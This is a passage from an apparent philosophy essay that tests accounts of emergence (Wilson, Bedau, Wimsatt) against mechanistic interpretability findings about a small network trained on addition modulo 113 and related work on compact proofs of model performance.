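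Removing frequency 52 from the scores changes A's totals but not B's, because B does not use that frequency. If A's five frequencies count equally, the total for the correct answer, 37, falls from 5 to 4. The total for 53 rises from 2.6 to 3.2, because frequency 52 was the only one lowering it. A still gives the right answer, but 37's lead over 53 shrinks from 2.4 to 0.8.

| Power | Network A | Network B | Adding modulo 113 |
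|---|---|---|---|
| To answer 37 when given 100 and 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To do worse if someone removes frequency 52 | Yes | No | No |
| To do worse if someone removes frequency 20 | No | Yes | No |

The last column follows from Wilson's view that whatever realises a feature must have all of that feature's powers. B also adds, so if doing worse without frequency 52 were a power of adding, B would have that power too, but it does not. So adding has some of the powers of A's weights and activations, but not all of them. If adding is a real property with effects, it is weakly emergent from those weights and activations.

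Wilson distinguishes powers partly by the conditions under which things exercise them. On her view, a plastic knife's shape has the power to cut wood on the condition that the knife is made of steel, though a plastic knife doesn't meet that condition. Adding may likewise have the power to be impaired by the loss of frequency 52, on the condition that the network uses that frequency. A's weights and activations have this power without the extra condition.

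Between the weights and the adding there are other properties, such as adding by means of rotations, which has more powers than adding alone. For example, a network that adds in this way will fail if someone erases its circles, whereas a network that has memorised a table of answers has no circles. A's weights have powers that its five frequencies lack, because the weights also produce the slightly harmful contributions to the scores that Nanda and colleagues found outside those frequencies.

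### A distinct property or a less specific description?

If adding lacks a power that A's weights and activations have, it cannot be identical with them, but this does not prove that adding is a property in its own right. Suppose Anna pressed the fire alarm. "Somebody pressed the alarm" is true because she did. It doesn't identify her, but it doesn't require a second person who also pressed the alarm. "Adds modulo 113" may similarly be a less specific description of the weights and activations.

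John Heil thinks the word "red" refers to many inexactly similar lower-level properties rather than to one higher-level property that all red things share. Wilson admits that her definition does not rule this out. She replies that the similarities might themselves be higher-level features, and that we should take apparent higher-level features at face value unless there is a good reason not to. This is a reasonable defence of the possibility of weak emergence, but it does not prove that adding is a case of it.

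A reductionist can also accept that adding is a real property but identify it with some other lower-level property. The most common proposal is that adding is the disjunctive property of having A's weights, or B's, or any others that work. Because this proposal is available, Wilson does not think multiple realisation is enough for weak emergence. She doesn't think it is necessary either, since a feature with only one possible realisation could still lack some of its base's powers.

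Her answer to the proposal depends on what it takes to have a disjunctive property. On the usual understanding, A has the disjunctive property by having A's weights. The property would then have the power to do worse without frequency 52. Adding lacks that power, so the two properties are not identical. A reductionist could reject the usual understanding and say that the disjunction has only the powers that all its members share. But then the disjunction would have fewer powers than A's weights, and the two sides would disagree only about whether the disjunction belongs to the lower level.

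Another proposal treats adding as one half of a conjunction. If A's base property is "adds and uses frequency 52", adding has fewer powers than the base property because it is only one of its two components. Wilson suggests that a higher-level feature may instead be related to its base as red is to scarlet. Scarlet is a specific way of being red, not redness combined with something else. This seems right for the network, since A adds by using these frequencies.

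A reductionist might say that adding belongs to the lower level because it follows from lower-level facts and laws. Wilson replies that a consequence of lower-level laws belongs to the lower level only if those laws can operate on it. By this test, adding is not a lower-level property. The rule for running a network requires its weights, so someone who knew only that the network adds modulo 113 could not calculate any neuron's activation.

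Feature directions, by contrast, pass the test, because the network's last set of weights operates on such combinations of activations to produce the scores. Wilson also offers another way of distinguishing levels, which assigns simple combinations of lower-level features to the lower level, and a feature direction is a simple combination because it is a weighted sum of activations. It therefore seems best to reject Distinctness for feature directions, as Kim did for mental states. A feature direction can affect the scores because it is a combination of activations, and it needs no powers besides theirs.

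### Does the adding cause anything?

A weakly emergent feature must have at least one causal power. Bennett objects that Wilson has built this requirement into the definition, so anyone who doubts that mental states have effects will deny that they are weakly emergent. Wilson agrees that the definition alone cannot show that anything has effects, and argues separately in each case that the feature does.

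One may well doubt that adding has effects, because giving the right answers is part of what it means to add. McLaughlin describes a version of functionalism on which a functional state is the state of being in some state or other that has certain effects. On this view, one can say that only the underlying state causes those effects. The brick's weight holds the door open, and to call the brick a doorstop is only to say that something about it does so. Likewise, A's weights and activations may cause the answer 37, while to say that A adds is only to say that something in the network reliably produces right answers. In that case adding could still appear in causal explanations, but it would have no causal powers and would not be weakly emergent.

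Wilson thinks this gives higher-level features too small a role, since sciences such as psychology seem to discover laws about what such features cause. Her view is more plausible for effects that are not part of the definition of adding. Suppose a program uses the network to set a clock with 113 hours. The clock shows the right time because the network adds, and the clock would still be right if B replaced A. The rotation algorithm is also a better candidate for a cause than adding is. The description "combines angles on circles" does not mention right answers, so we learn something when we find that combining angles produces them.

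McLaughlin also thinks that we need an explanation of how two causes can share an effect in this way, since the base would have produced the effect even without the emergent event. In the network, however, A's weights and connections cannot exist without the adding. Bennett uses this kind of connection to answer Kim differently. She proposes that two causes overdetermine an effect only if each could have occurred without the other and would still have produced it. The network's weights and its adding do not meet this condition.

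Wilson rejects the condition. She imagines two people who agree that each will throw a ball at a window only if the other does. Neither would have thrown without the other, yet when both throw, they overdetermine the window's breaking. Although she and Bennett disagree about this, both can say that the network's answer is not overdetermined in the way the window's breaking is.

### Which sets of powers count?

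A base with four powers has 2⁴ − 2 = 14 sets that contain some but not all of them, and a base with twenty has more than a million. One of these sets might contain only the power to answer 37 when given 100 and 50 and the power to do worse without frequency 52. No scientist would use a property with just these two powers. Paolini Paoletti (2024), in *Not So Weak Emergence*, therefore asks why only some sets of powers belong to a higher-level property, and why each belongs to the particular property it does.

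Wilson mostly leaves it to scientists to find out which higher-level features there are, but she describes two ways they may arise. One is through constraints that remove some of the independent ways a system's parts can vary. For instance, the atoms of a rigid ball cannot move independently, so describing their motion requires far fewer numbers than it would if the same atoms formed a gas. Paolini Paoletti objects that only some constraints produce a higher-level property, which leaves unexplained why those constraints do and others don't.

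The other way is through evolution. Wilson takes this from the philosopher Bellazzi, who suggests that evolution has indirectly selected some of a molecule's chemical powers because of what they do in living things. Training may play a similar role in networks. It adjusted A's weights to make right answers more likely, and frequency 52 mattered only because it helped with this. That gives us a reason to group the powers to give right answers and leave out the power to do worse without frequency 52.

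Paolini Paoletti thinks the explanation should start from the higher-level property instead, and that certain powers belong together because they all depend on it. This answers his questions directly, but it requires more of the property than Wilson's definition does.

### Physicalism and premise 2

Wilson intends weak emergence to be compatible with physicalism, the view that the world is fundamentally physical. McLaughlin objects that her definition does not guarantee this. If a fundamental law of nature linked a certain brain state with pain, and pain had some but not all of the brain state's powers, pain would be weakly emergent by her definition. But physicalism would be false, because a fundamental law would mention pain. He proposes also requiring that the linking law hold because of physical laws and conditions. Wilson accepts that such an amendment may be justified, though she would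 attach it to the condition on powers and keep the same notion of dependence for both kinds of emergence.

The network meets this stricter requirement. No fundamental law links A's weights with adding, since the link follows from arithmetic and the rule for running the network. The circuit explanation also shows how the weights make the network add. Such an explanation supports the claim that the adding is weakly emergent, because it rules out the fundamental link that worried McLaughlin.

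So premise 2 of the removal argument, that whatever has a full explanation is not emergent, is false if "emergent" means weakly emergent in Wilson's sense. Researchers confirm one condition of weak emergence, that adding has no powers beyond those of its base, when they trace the network's answers to its weights and activations. They can find powers that the base has and adding lacks by removing individual frequencies and comparing networks. Neither kind of evidence settles whether adding is a property in its own right or whether it has effects, so someone who denies either claim can still deny that adding is emergent.

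Mechanistic research could also refute a particular claim of weak emergence. If Nanda and colleagues had found a memorised table in A, the network would have had no rotation algorithm, so that algorithm could not have been emergent. They found the algorithm instead. If it is weakly emergent, it was weakly emergent before they found it, because Wilson's definition does not depend on what anyone knows.

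## Emergence as what only simulation can derive

Jessica Wilson's weak emergence concerns what a property can cause, but Mark Bedau uses the same term for properties that can be derived only by simulation. A circuit explanation would show that a behaviour is not emergent in Bedau's sense if it gave a quicker way to derive the behaviour than simulating the network.

### Bedau's definition

Bedau's "Weak Emergence" (1997) considers a system S whose small parts change according to a rule D, the microdynamic. A macrostate P is a state of the system as a whole, such as how many of its parts are active. P is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive P from D and S's external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting state and anything that later affects the system from outside. Simulating S means applying D to the starting state, then to each resulting state,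 until P appears.

The Game of Life, one of Bedau's examples, is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same simple rule. Each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell becomes alive if exactly three are.

The R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, grows and breaks up for 1,103 steps. After that there are always 116 live cells, in small groups that stay still, blink or move steadily away. The number 116 can be derived from the rule and the five starting cells by running the automaton, but there is no known way to derive it without computing the intermediate steps. Looking it up is not a shortcut, since somebody had to run the automaton to find it.

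The glider, also a pattern of five cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If nothing is in its way, it will move 1,000 cells in 4,000 steps, and simulating four steps is enough to establish this. The R-pentomino's final state therefore seems to be weakly emergent and the glider's position does not, although the same rule governs both.

Havlík reports that, for Bedau, even a Laplacean supercalculator, an imaginary being with unlimited powers of calculation, would have to simulate a weakly emergent system to derive its behaviour. Broad's archangel, by contrast, could not deduce an emergent property at all. Bedau's definition requires P to be derivable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes his view among those that take the base to determine everything about the whole. Bedau can therefore accept that a network's behaviour follows entirely from its weights.

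Bedau later put the point in terms of explanations that cannot be compressed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, one can derive a weakly emergent state only by repeatedly applying the microdynamic to all the earlier small-scale states. The explanation of the glider's position can be much shorter because it leaves out nearly all of this detail.

It is hard to prove that no shortcut exists. Mathematicians have shown that no general method can predict what every pattern in the Game of Life will eventually do, but a particular pattern may still have a shortcut. Finding one for the R-pentomino would show that its final state was never weakly emergent, because the definition depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone knows them.

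### Havlík's argument about training

Havlík suggests that a similar principle applies to neural networks. He prefers the word "realisation" to "simulation" because he thinks nobody can infer a network's abilities except "by making them occur". Training does this by gradually adjusting the weights until the network has those abilities.

His main evidence is that networks are extremely sensitive to their starting weights. He cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could affect the result as much as choosing all the starting weights afresh. He compares this to the weather, where tiny differences also grow into large ones.

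Havlík's complaint about "demystifying" emergence is a response to a study by Li and colleagues of how a large language model learned to generalise. They found that the routes that training examples took through the model were random at first and later became more structured and more alike, and they offered this as a mechanistic explanation. Havlík argues that the general ability is emergent precisely because it cannot be deduced from such details.

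Sensitivity alone does not show that simulation is necessary. Take a fraction between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole number from the result, and repeat. Two starting fractions that differ by 10⁻¹⁰ will be far apart after about 33 steps, so this process is very sensitive too. But if we start with 1/7, the sequence goes to 2/7, 4/7, and back to 1/7. Because it repeats every three steps, we can tell that it will be at 2/7 after 100 steps without doing 100 doublings.

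Havlík's argument also combines two derivations. The first goes from the finished weights to the network's answers, and its microdynamic is the rule for running the network. The second goes from the starting weights and the training data to the finished weights, and its microdynamic is the training algorithm. There may be a shortcut for only one of them.

### The finished network

Running the modular-addition network on one pair of numbers takes more than 200,000 multiplications. The circuit yields a much shorter formula, which multiplies the cosine from each of the five circles by a coefficient and adds the results. Nanda and colleagues found that these five coefficients were enough to approximate all 113³ = 1,442,897 of the network's scores. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on pairs outside the training set fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

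The researchers had to run the network first to get the coefficients, because they fitted the formula to its scores, but the answer does not depend on the exact coefficients. The five cosines all peak at the correct answer, so that answer has the highest total whenever the coefficients are positive. For 100 and 50, we can subtract 113 from 150 and get 37 without calculating any cosines.

The formula only approximates the scores, and the only known way to get them exactly is to run the network. The exact scores might therefore be weakly emergent, if they count as a macrostate at all. But the ability to add concerns which answer has the highest score, and the formula is a shortcut for finding that. Havlík's claim is therefore false of this ability, at least once training has finished. By Bedau's definition, the ability was never weakly emergent, even when nobody knew the formula.

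This conclusion assumes that the part of the scores outside the formula never puts a wrong answer ahead of the right one. Nanda and colleagues could check this by running the network on all 12,769 pairs. A derivation without any simulation would have to show this from the weights.

### Which frequencies will training produce?

The circuit does not help us predict the outcome of training in the same way. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks to add modulo 59, each with its own random starting weights and random choice of training pairs. Most used three to five frequencies, and the frequencies they used were spread roughly evenly over the 29 possible ones. Knowing only that a network will use four of the 29 still leaves 23,751 possible combinations.

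We can explain the even spread without training any networks. Suppose we relabel every number by doubling it modulo 59. The sum 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, which is still correct, and every other sum stays correct too. A network receives the numbers only as arbitrary symbols, so it learns equally well with either set of labels. Doubling turns each frequency into a different one, and multiplying by other numbers can turn any frequency into any other. The task therefore cannot favour one frequency over another, so which frequencies a network uses must depend on the random starting weights and training pairs.

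So the even spread is not weakly emergent. It is less clear whether the frequencies a particular network uses are weakly emergent. They can be derived from its starting weights, its training pairs and the training algorithm, as Bedau requires. But random starting weights contain some frequencies more strongly than others, and this may help to determine which ones the network eventually uses. If so, one could predict the likely frequencies from the starting weights and avoid at least some of the simulation.

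Researchers can also influence the outcome without predicting it in detail. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared several learning rules on addition modulo 31. One rule produced a network that still depended on its leading frequencies but spread this dependence over more frequencies than the standard network did.

The timing is partly predictable once training is under way. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only its five frequencies and how well it did without them. Both measures changed steadily before the network suddenly began to answer new pairs correctly, at around 10,000 rounds. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) likewise notes that the parts responsible for the sudden improvement were present before it happened. Someone who tracked these parts could expect the improvement, but would first have to run the training far enough to see them.

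Havlík's argument is therefore more plausible for training than for the finished network. Even for training, it shows at most that certain details, such as which five frequencies a given network will use, cannot be derived without simulating the process.

### Measuring the shortcut

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure how much a circuit shortens a derivation. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and on average the networks got 99.92% of them right.

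These networks have one attention head and no layer of neurons. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. For example, given 5, 12, 30 and 31, it puts about 77% of its weight on 31 and nearly all the rest on 30, so 31 gets the highest score.

For each network, the researchers wanted to prove that it answers at least x% of all inputs correctly. Each proof combines a general mathematical argument with a calculation from the network's weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and its tightness by how close the guaranteed accuracy came to the true accuracy. They devised 102 ways of constructing the proofs, which differ in how much they use the explanation of how the network works.

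The longest proof runs the network on every input, which is simulation in Bedau's terms. It requires no understanding of the network, and its guarantee is exact.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. A mixture of smaller numbers cannot push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of those numbers could alone, so the proof only has to check inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other.

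The shortest proofs also use the finding that the head's weights depend almost entirely on the size of each number. Wherever this account leaves something out, the proof assumes that the missing part has the most harmful value possible. This is stricter than ordinary ablation, which is not designed to find that value.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy | Quantities left unexplained |
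|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ (about 1 billion) |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) |
| Use the full account of the attention head | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ (about 8,000) |

The last column shows how many numbers someone would still have to find by observation if the explanation were correct. The explanation reduces both this count and the length of the proof, but it also weakens the guarantee. The proof in the last row is about 67 million times shorter than the exhaustive one, but it can guarantee only 70% accuracy for networks that are almost perfectly accurate.

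A guarantee can be weak even when the explanation is good. Without one mathematical technique for combining two quantities, the guarantee in the last row would drop to 34.9%, though the proof would be about the same length. The quality of the explanation also matters. Among proofs that simplified the attention head in the same way, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that the simplification fitted better. The correlation was moderate, with an R² of 0.41 for the type of proof that showed it most clearly.

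*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for judging explanations, measuring accuracy by the tightness of the bound and simplicity by the shortness of the proof. The method can also help decide between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks that combine two operations into one, as when two successive shuffles of a pack of cards amount to a single shuffle. Researchers had published conflicting accounts of how such networks work. The paper's new account yielded shorter proofs of tighter bounds than the earlier ones.

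Under Bedau's definition, a state either can or cannot be derived without simulation. The proofs suggest that we could instead treat weak emergence as a matter of degree, and ask how much shorter than simulation a derivation can be while still guaranteeing a given accuracy.

### The part that resists compression

Gross and colleagues' shortest proofs lose accuracy partly because small errors accumulate. Suppose we round 100 receipts to the nearest pound. Each can be wrong by up to 50p, so the total could be wrong by £50, but the errors usually cancel out to within a few pounds. Without adding up the pence, we can guarantee only that the rounded total is within £50 of the true one.

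The same thing happened with the attention head, where how strongly it attends to each number depends on the product of several matrices. Gross and colleagues could approximate this product by a single simple pattern with little error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They knew of no way to show that the errors stay small without multiplying the matrices in full.

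They suspect that many networks have no short, understandable reason why such errors do not build up. If they are right, the harmlessness of the errors may be weakly emergent even in a network whose main mechanism we understand. However, their evidence comes only from very simple networks, and they have not proved that no shorter argument exists.

Yip and colleagues applied the method to modular addition. They had found that the layer's neurons approximate an integral, and they used this to calculate a limit on the layer's error. For their main network, the actual error was 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The limits they could prove were more than ten times as large, at 48% to 70%. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the neurons' errors offset one another. Even so, a limit below 100% is informative and holds for every input,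 and the computation it requires grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and possible answers. The limit covers only one layer's approximation, so it does not by itself prove that the whole network adds correctly.

The same study suggests that what an explanation leaves out is not always noise. The pizza algorithm was supposed to describe these networks, but its formula accounted for only 86% of the variance in their scores, while the clock formula accounted for 98%. The difference, which had looked like a minor imperfection, came from weaker but regular signals in the neurons, typically at twice each neuron's main frequency. These signals compensate for the pizza algorithm's weakness when two numbers lie on opposite sides of a circle.

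### Wolfram on irreducible computation

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram doubts that explanations like these will be available in general. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its result with substantially less work than running it. Wolfram thinks training typically finds processes of this kind, which happen to give the right results. We can trace all their steps, but he does not expect a general explanation of why they work.

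Wolfram's evidence comes mainly from systems much simpler than ordinary neural networks. In one experiment, each position in a grid could follow either of two rules, and the aim was to produce a pattern that survived for exactly 50 steps. The training procedure changed the rule at one random position and kept the change if the result was no worse. This repeatedly succeeded, but most of the solutions looked complicated and had no recognisable mechanism. Wolfram could construct a simple solution by using the second rule at a single, well-chosen position, but the training procedure did not normally find it.

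The modular-addition network is a counterexample if Wolfram's claim is about every trained network. Training produced its circles without anyone designing them, and they provide a shortcut. Wolfram allows for such cases, because he thinks every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility". The disagreement is then about how common these pockets are and whether they include the behaviours we want to explain.

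His results may not extend to neural networks. His procedure kept any change that did not make the result worse, so it did not favour simple solutions over complicated ones. Nanda and colleagues trained their network with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. They found that without weight decay or something similar, their networks did not switch late in training from memorised answers to a general method. A complicated appearance is also weak evidence of irreducibility, since the weights of the modular-addition network show no obvious pattern until one applies a Fourier transform.

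The number of successive steps matters too. The R-pentomino goes through 1,103 steps, each of which depends on the last, while the modular-addition network has only one layer of attention and one of neurons. A language model is more like the automaton because it has many layers and, when it writes a long answer, runs them all again for each token, using the tokens it has already produced. Some of what it does may therefore be irreducible, even if many of its abilities are not.

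### Shortcuts and traces

A mechanistic explanation can be complete without providing a shortcut. We could explain the R-pentomino's final state by listing every relevant cell at each of the 1,103 steps, along with its number of live neighbours. This explanation would identify the parts, what they do and how they affect one another, without gaps. But it would be as long as the simulation, so the final state could still be weakly emergent.

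Premise 2 of the removal argument, that whatever has a full explanation is not emergent, is therefore false if "emergent" means weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. It would be true if it were limited to explanations that let us derive the behaviour without simulation. The modular-addition network's ability to add is not weakly emergent, because the formula lets us derive it in this way. A complete record of the network's activations would not have been enough.

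The account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 falls between a shortcut and a trace. The attribution graph, including its error terms, comes from a single run of the model, so the graph as a whole is a trace of that run. But its feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 lets us predict the last digit of 86 + 29 before running the model, if the model uses the same path for that sum.

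## Emergence as dependence on organisation

An inductor, a capacitor and a resistor connected in a closed loop with a voltage source can form an oscillator, a circuit in which the current swings back and forth at a steady frequency. None of these parts oscillates by itself. Engineers can deduce the frequency from the properties of the parts and how they are connected. In *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006), the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt still considers this a clear case of emergence, and concludes that emergence cannot consist in a failure of explanation.

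Wimsatt calls a property of a whole emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. He argued in *Aggregativity* (1997) that most scientists use the word this way. A reductive explanation, in his sense, accounts for a property through the parts' own properties and their interactions. Such an explanation usually shows how the property depends on the parts' organisation, so it tends to confirm that the property is emergent. If he is right, premise 2 of the removal argument is false, because a property can be fully explained and still be emergent.

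### Four tests for an aggregate

Wimsatt defines emergence through its opposite. A property is aggregative if it passes four tests:

- **Swapping parts:** the property stays the same if we rearrange the parts or exchange them for others of the same kind.
- **Changing the number of parts:** if we add or remove parts, the property changes at most in amount.
- **Taking apart and reassembling:** the property stays the same if we divide the whole into groups of parts and put them together again.
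- **No cooperation or inhibition:** the parts do not help or hinder one another in producing the property.

A property that fails any of these tests is emergent. Mass passes all four, if we ignore relativity. Volume does not, because salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and water did separately. Nor does the stability of a pile of rocks, since the pile may collapse if a large rock at the bottom swaps places with a small one at the top.

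Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, fails the fourth test because its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would separately. The idea behind this test is older than the philosophical use of the word "emergence". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that the influences of a living thing's elements do not simply add up, and George Henry Lewes first called such a position emergence in 1875.

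A property can seem to pass the tests because we have overlooked some of the organisation. Wimsatt gives the example of ideal amplifiers in a chain, each multiplying the strength of a signal by a fixed factor. If the factors are 2, 3 and 5, the chain multiplies the signal by 30, whatever the order. But suppose the first two amplifiers receive the same signal, and the third amplifies the sum of their outputs. The total factor is (2 + 3) × 5 = 25. If the amplifiers with factors 3 and 5 change places, it becomes (2 + 5) × 3 = 21. The order made no difference in the first case only because we kept the amplifiers in a chain, which is itself a way of organising them.

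### Swapping neurons in the modular-addition network

The number of weights in the modular-addition network is an aggregative property. Each of the 512 neurons has 128 incoming and 128 outgoing weights, so removing any neuron takes away 256 weights. Moving weights around does not change the total, and no weight affects how many others there are. We can also count the weights layer by layer and add up the results.

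The result of the first test for the network's ability to add depends on what we swap. If we swap two neurons along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, the network gives the same scores as before, because each score is a sum of the neurons' contributions and the order of the terms does not affect a sum.

Now suppose we exchange only the two neurons' outgoing weights. If their activations are 3 and 1, and their outgoing weights for some candidate answer are 2 and −1, they contribute 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5 to that answer's score. After the exchange, they contribute 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1.

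One such exchange would probably produce few wrong answers, because the other 510 neurons would continue as before. A systematic exchange would do more damage. Nanda and colleagues found that a neuron that specialises in one frequency usually has outgoing weights of the same frequency. Imagine an idealised version of the network in which we give the neurons for each circle the outgoing weights that belong to another. The neurons for k = 14 still find the position of a + b on their own circle, but the weights now compare it with the position of c on the circle with k = 35. Their contribution to the score for c becomes

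cos(2π(14(a + b) − 35c)/113).

This is highest when 35c and 14(a + b) leave the same remainder when divided by 113. For a = 100 and b = 50, that happens at c = 60. The table shows the result of reassigning the weights of all five circles.

| Frequency of the neurons | Frequency of their new outgoing weights | Candidate they favour for 100 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 35 | 60 |
| 35 | 41 | 106 |
| 41 | 42 | 98 |
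| 42 | 52 | 69 |
| 52 | 14 | 89 |

Before the exchange, all five circles favoured the correct answer, 37. If the circles count equally, the exchange lowers 37's total from 5 to about 0.13, while 60's total is about 1.14. The network now gets the sum wrong, although it has the same neurons and weights as before.

The result of the test therefore depends on what counts as a part. The ability to add passes if each part is a neuron with all its connections, because the connections then move with the neurons, but it fails if the parts are the neurons alone and the connections belong to their organisation. Wimsatt counts a property as truly aggregative only if it passes under every physically possible way of dividing the system, so this one failure is enough to make the ability to add emergent.

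### The other three tests

Changing the number of parts also gives mixed results for the ability to add. Nanda and colleagues found that the scores come almost entirely from the neurons, and little from the connection that bypasses them. If we duplicated every neuron with its connections, all the scores would roughly double and the answers would stay the same. But if we removed all the neurons except one, the network could not add, whereas a single brick from a wall still has mass. A single neuron's outgoing weights rank the candidates in a fixed order, and its activation is never negative, so the same candidate would score highest whenever the neuron was active.

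The third test again depends on the choice of parts. If we divide the neurons into two groups, run each group with its original connections and add their scores, the result is unchanged. If we reassemble the neurons with their connections mixed up, the test fails for the same reason as the first. Wimsatt acknowledges that his tests may not be fully independent.

The cooperation is between the signals from the two input numbers. The neurons are all in the same layer, so they do not act on one another directly. To see why the cooperation is necessary, suppose that every score were the sum of one amount that depended only on a and another that depended only on b.

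We can then compare the right answer with a wrong answer, the one that is one too high. If a is fixed and b runs through its 113 possible values, the right answer takes each candidate value exactly once, and so does the wrong answer. Over these 113 pairs, a therefore contributes the same total to the scores of the right answers as to those of the wrong answers. The same reasoning applies to b. Over all 12,769 pairs, the right and wrong answers would therefore have the same average score, so the right answer could not always score higher.

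A network cannot do modular addition if its parts process the two numbers separately and only add the results. The actual network combines the numbers in terms such as cos(wa) cos(wb), so it fails the fourth test.

### What the circuit explanation contributes

Researchers could show that a large language model's abilities depend on organisation by shuffling its weights and watching its performance collapse, without knowing how any of those abilities work. With a circuit explanation, they can also understand which rearrangements matter and why. In the modular-addition network, the explanation predicts that exchanging outgoing weights between neurons with different frequencies will harm performance, because the weights will then compare positions on different circles.

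These facts about rearrangement were true before Nanda and colleagues discovered the circuit, so the ability was already emergent in Wimsatt's sense and remained so afterwards. Wimsatt rejects the suggestion, which he associates with Hempel and Ernest Nagel, that emergence is only a feature of our knowledge. He argues that we can vary our theories and the system separately, and so distinguish their effects.

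Wimsatt expects scientists to recognise more emergence as they learn more, whereas Hempel and Oppenheim expected properties to lose their emergent status as science advanced. Early in an investigation, researchers often treat the parts as alike and ignore most of their interactions, which makes a system look more aggregative than it is. Wimsatt cites the human genome project, whose researchers had to extend their work from human genes to comparisons with other species and studies of development. His view is plausible as a general pattern but not as a rule, because researchers may also discover that an apparent interaction was an artefact of their method.

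### Parts that change their role

Wimsatt builds on a distinction by the biologist Richard Levins. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, we can learn everything about the parts by studying each in isolation. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together, and it may be hard even to say what they are. A trained network has something in common with both. Each neuron follows a simple rule known in advance, but training adjusts the neuron's weights to those of the other neurons, and researchers still struggle to find the most useful way to divide a large language model into parts.

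Philosophers of mechanism disagree about whether one can explain evolved systems by assigning functions to their parts. The debate is mainly about the brain, where the same cells may do different things in different situations. William Bechtel thinks that mechanistic explanation requires attention to the whole system, because researchers must know how the system is organised before they can look for the parts responsible. He and Arnon Levy have also suggested that mechanisms can change their organisation or be temporary.

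Michael Silberstein, Anthony Chemero and Robert Bishop disagree. They hold that mechanistic explanation fails when the context determines what the parts do, a view they call contextual emergence. The explanation must then come from the organisation of the whole, such as a pattern of connections that systems with very different parts can share. One of their examples is a layer of fluid heated from below, whose particles form stable units that circulate in a regular pattern. They do not regard every constraint as emergent, and exclude the pressure of a container's walls on a gas.

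In *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, Burnston (2022) agrees that context affects what parts do, but denies that this rules out mechanistic explanation. Researchers can look for a further mechanism that detects the context and reorganises the parts. He compares this to Plinko, a game in which a ball bounces between obstacles on a board. If a hidden lever rearranges the obstacles, the ball can take different paths. The lever and its gears explain the new arrangement, and ordinary collisions explain each path through it.

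Burnston argues that neuroscientists often find such mechanisms. In a 2008 experiment by Cohen and Newsome, monkeys watched moving dots and judged whether most were going up or down in one task, and left or right in another. A neuron that responds to motion up and to the left and one that responds to motion up and to the right support the same answer in the first task and opposite answers in the second. The random fluctuations of such pairs were more strongly correlated in the first task, which suggests that the brain had regrouped the neurons to suit the decision.

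This experiment is better evidence for the regrouping than for its mechanism. Cohen and Newsome only suggested that signals from frontal areas of the brain might be responsible. Burnston has better support from a 2010 study of working memory by Warden and Miller, in which some cells represented which task the monkey was doing and apparently influenced how other cells held objects in memory. He accepts that none of his examples is a complete explanation.

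The attention heads of a transformer are a clearer case, because how much information a head takes from each position in the input depends on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that in one head of the modular-addition network, the attention to the first number rises and falls with frequency 35 as the inputs vary. The flow of information therefore changes from one pair of numbers to another, and we know why, because the network calculates the attention from its weights and the two numbers. At least in this network, context-sensitivity does not prevent a mechanistic explanation.

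Silberstein complains that mechanists who accept this much flexibility are only describing contextual emergence in their own vocabulary. Burnston answers that the two sides still disagree on a practical matter, whether researchers should keep looking for lower-level mechanisms after describing the organisation of the whole. He thinks they should. Wimsatt's view is compatible with this advice, since a property can depend on organisation even if we know exactly what produces and changes that organisation.

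### Does a mechanism reduce the whole to its parts?

Molina Marchese (2026), in *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations*, argues that mechanistic explanations of the mind are reductive because mechanists explain a phenomenon by identifying it with a type of mechanism. On their view, the mechanism is the phenomenon. Molina Marchese uses this point to answer the objection that the whole is not reducible to its parts. The objection draws on two features of mechanisms. Parts at the same level cause changes in one another but constitute the whole instead of causing it, and the same part can contribute to many different phenomena.

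This may overstate what a mechanistic explanation needs. Networks that use different frequencies can all add modulo 113, so the ability to add is not identical to any one network's mechanism. But we can still explain how a particular network adds.

Even if Molina Marchese is right that every mechanistic explanation is a reduction, Wimsatt would have no reason to object, because his notion of emergence allows reduction. Molina Marchese's own example of a copper statue of Don Quixote helps to show why. The statue is only copper in a certain shape. If someone melts it down, the copper's mass remains the same, but the statue no longer exists. The statue depends on the arrangement of the copper, even if it is identical with the copper arranged that way.

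### Composition in image networks

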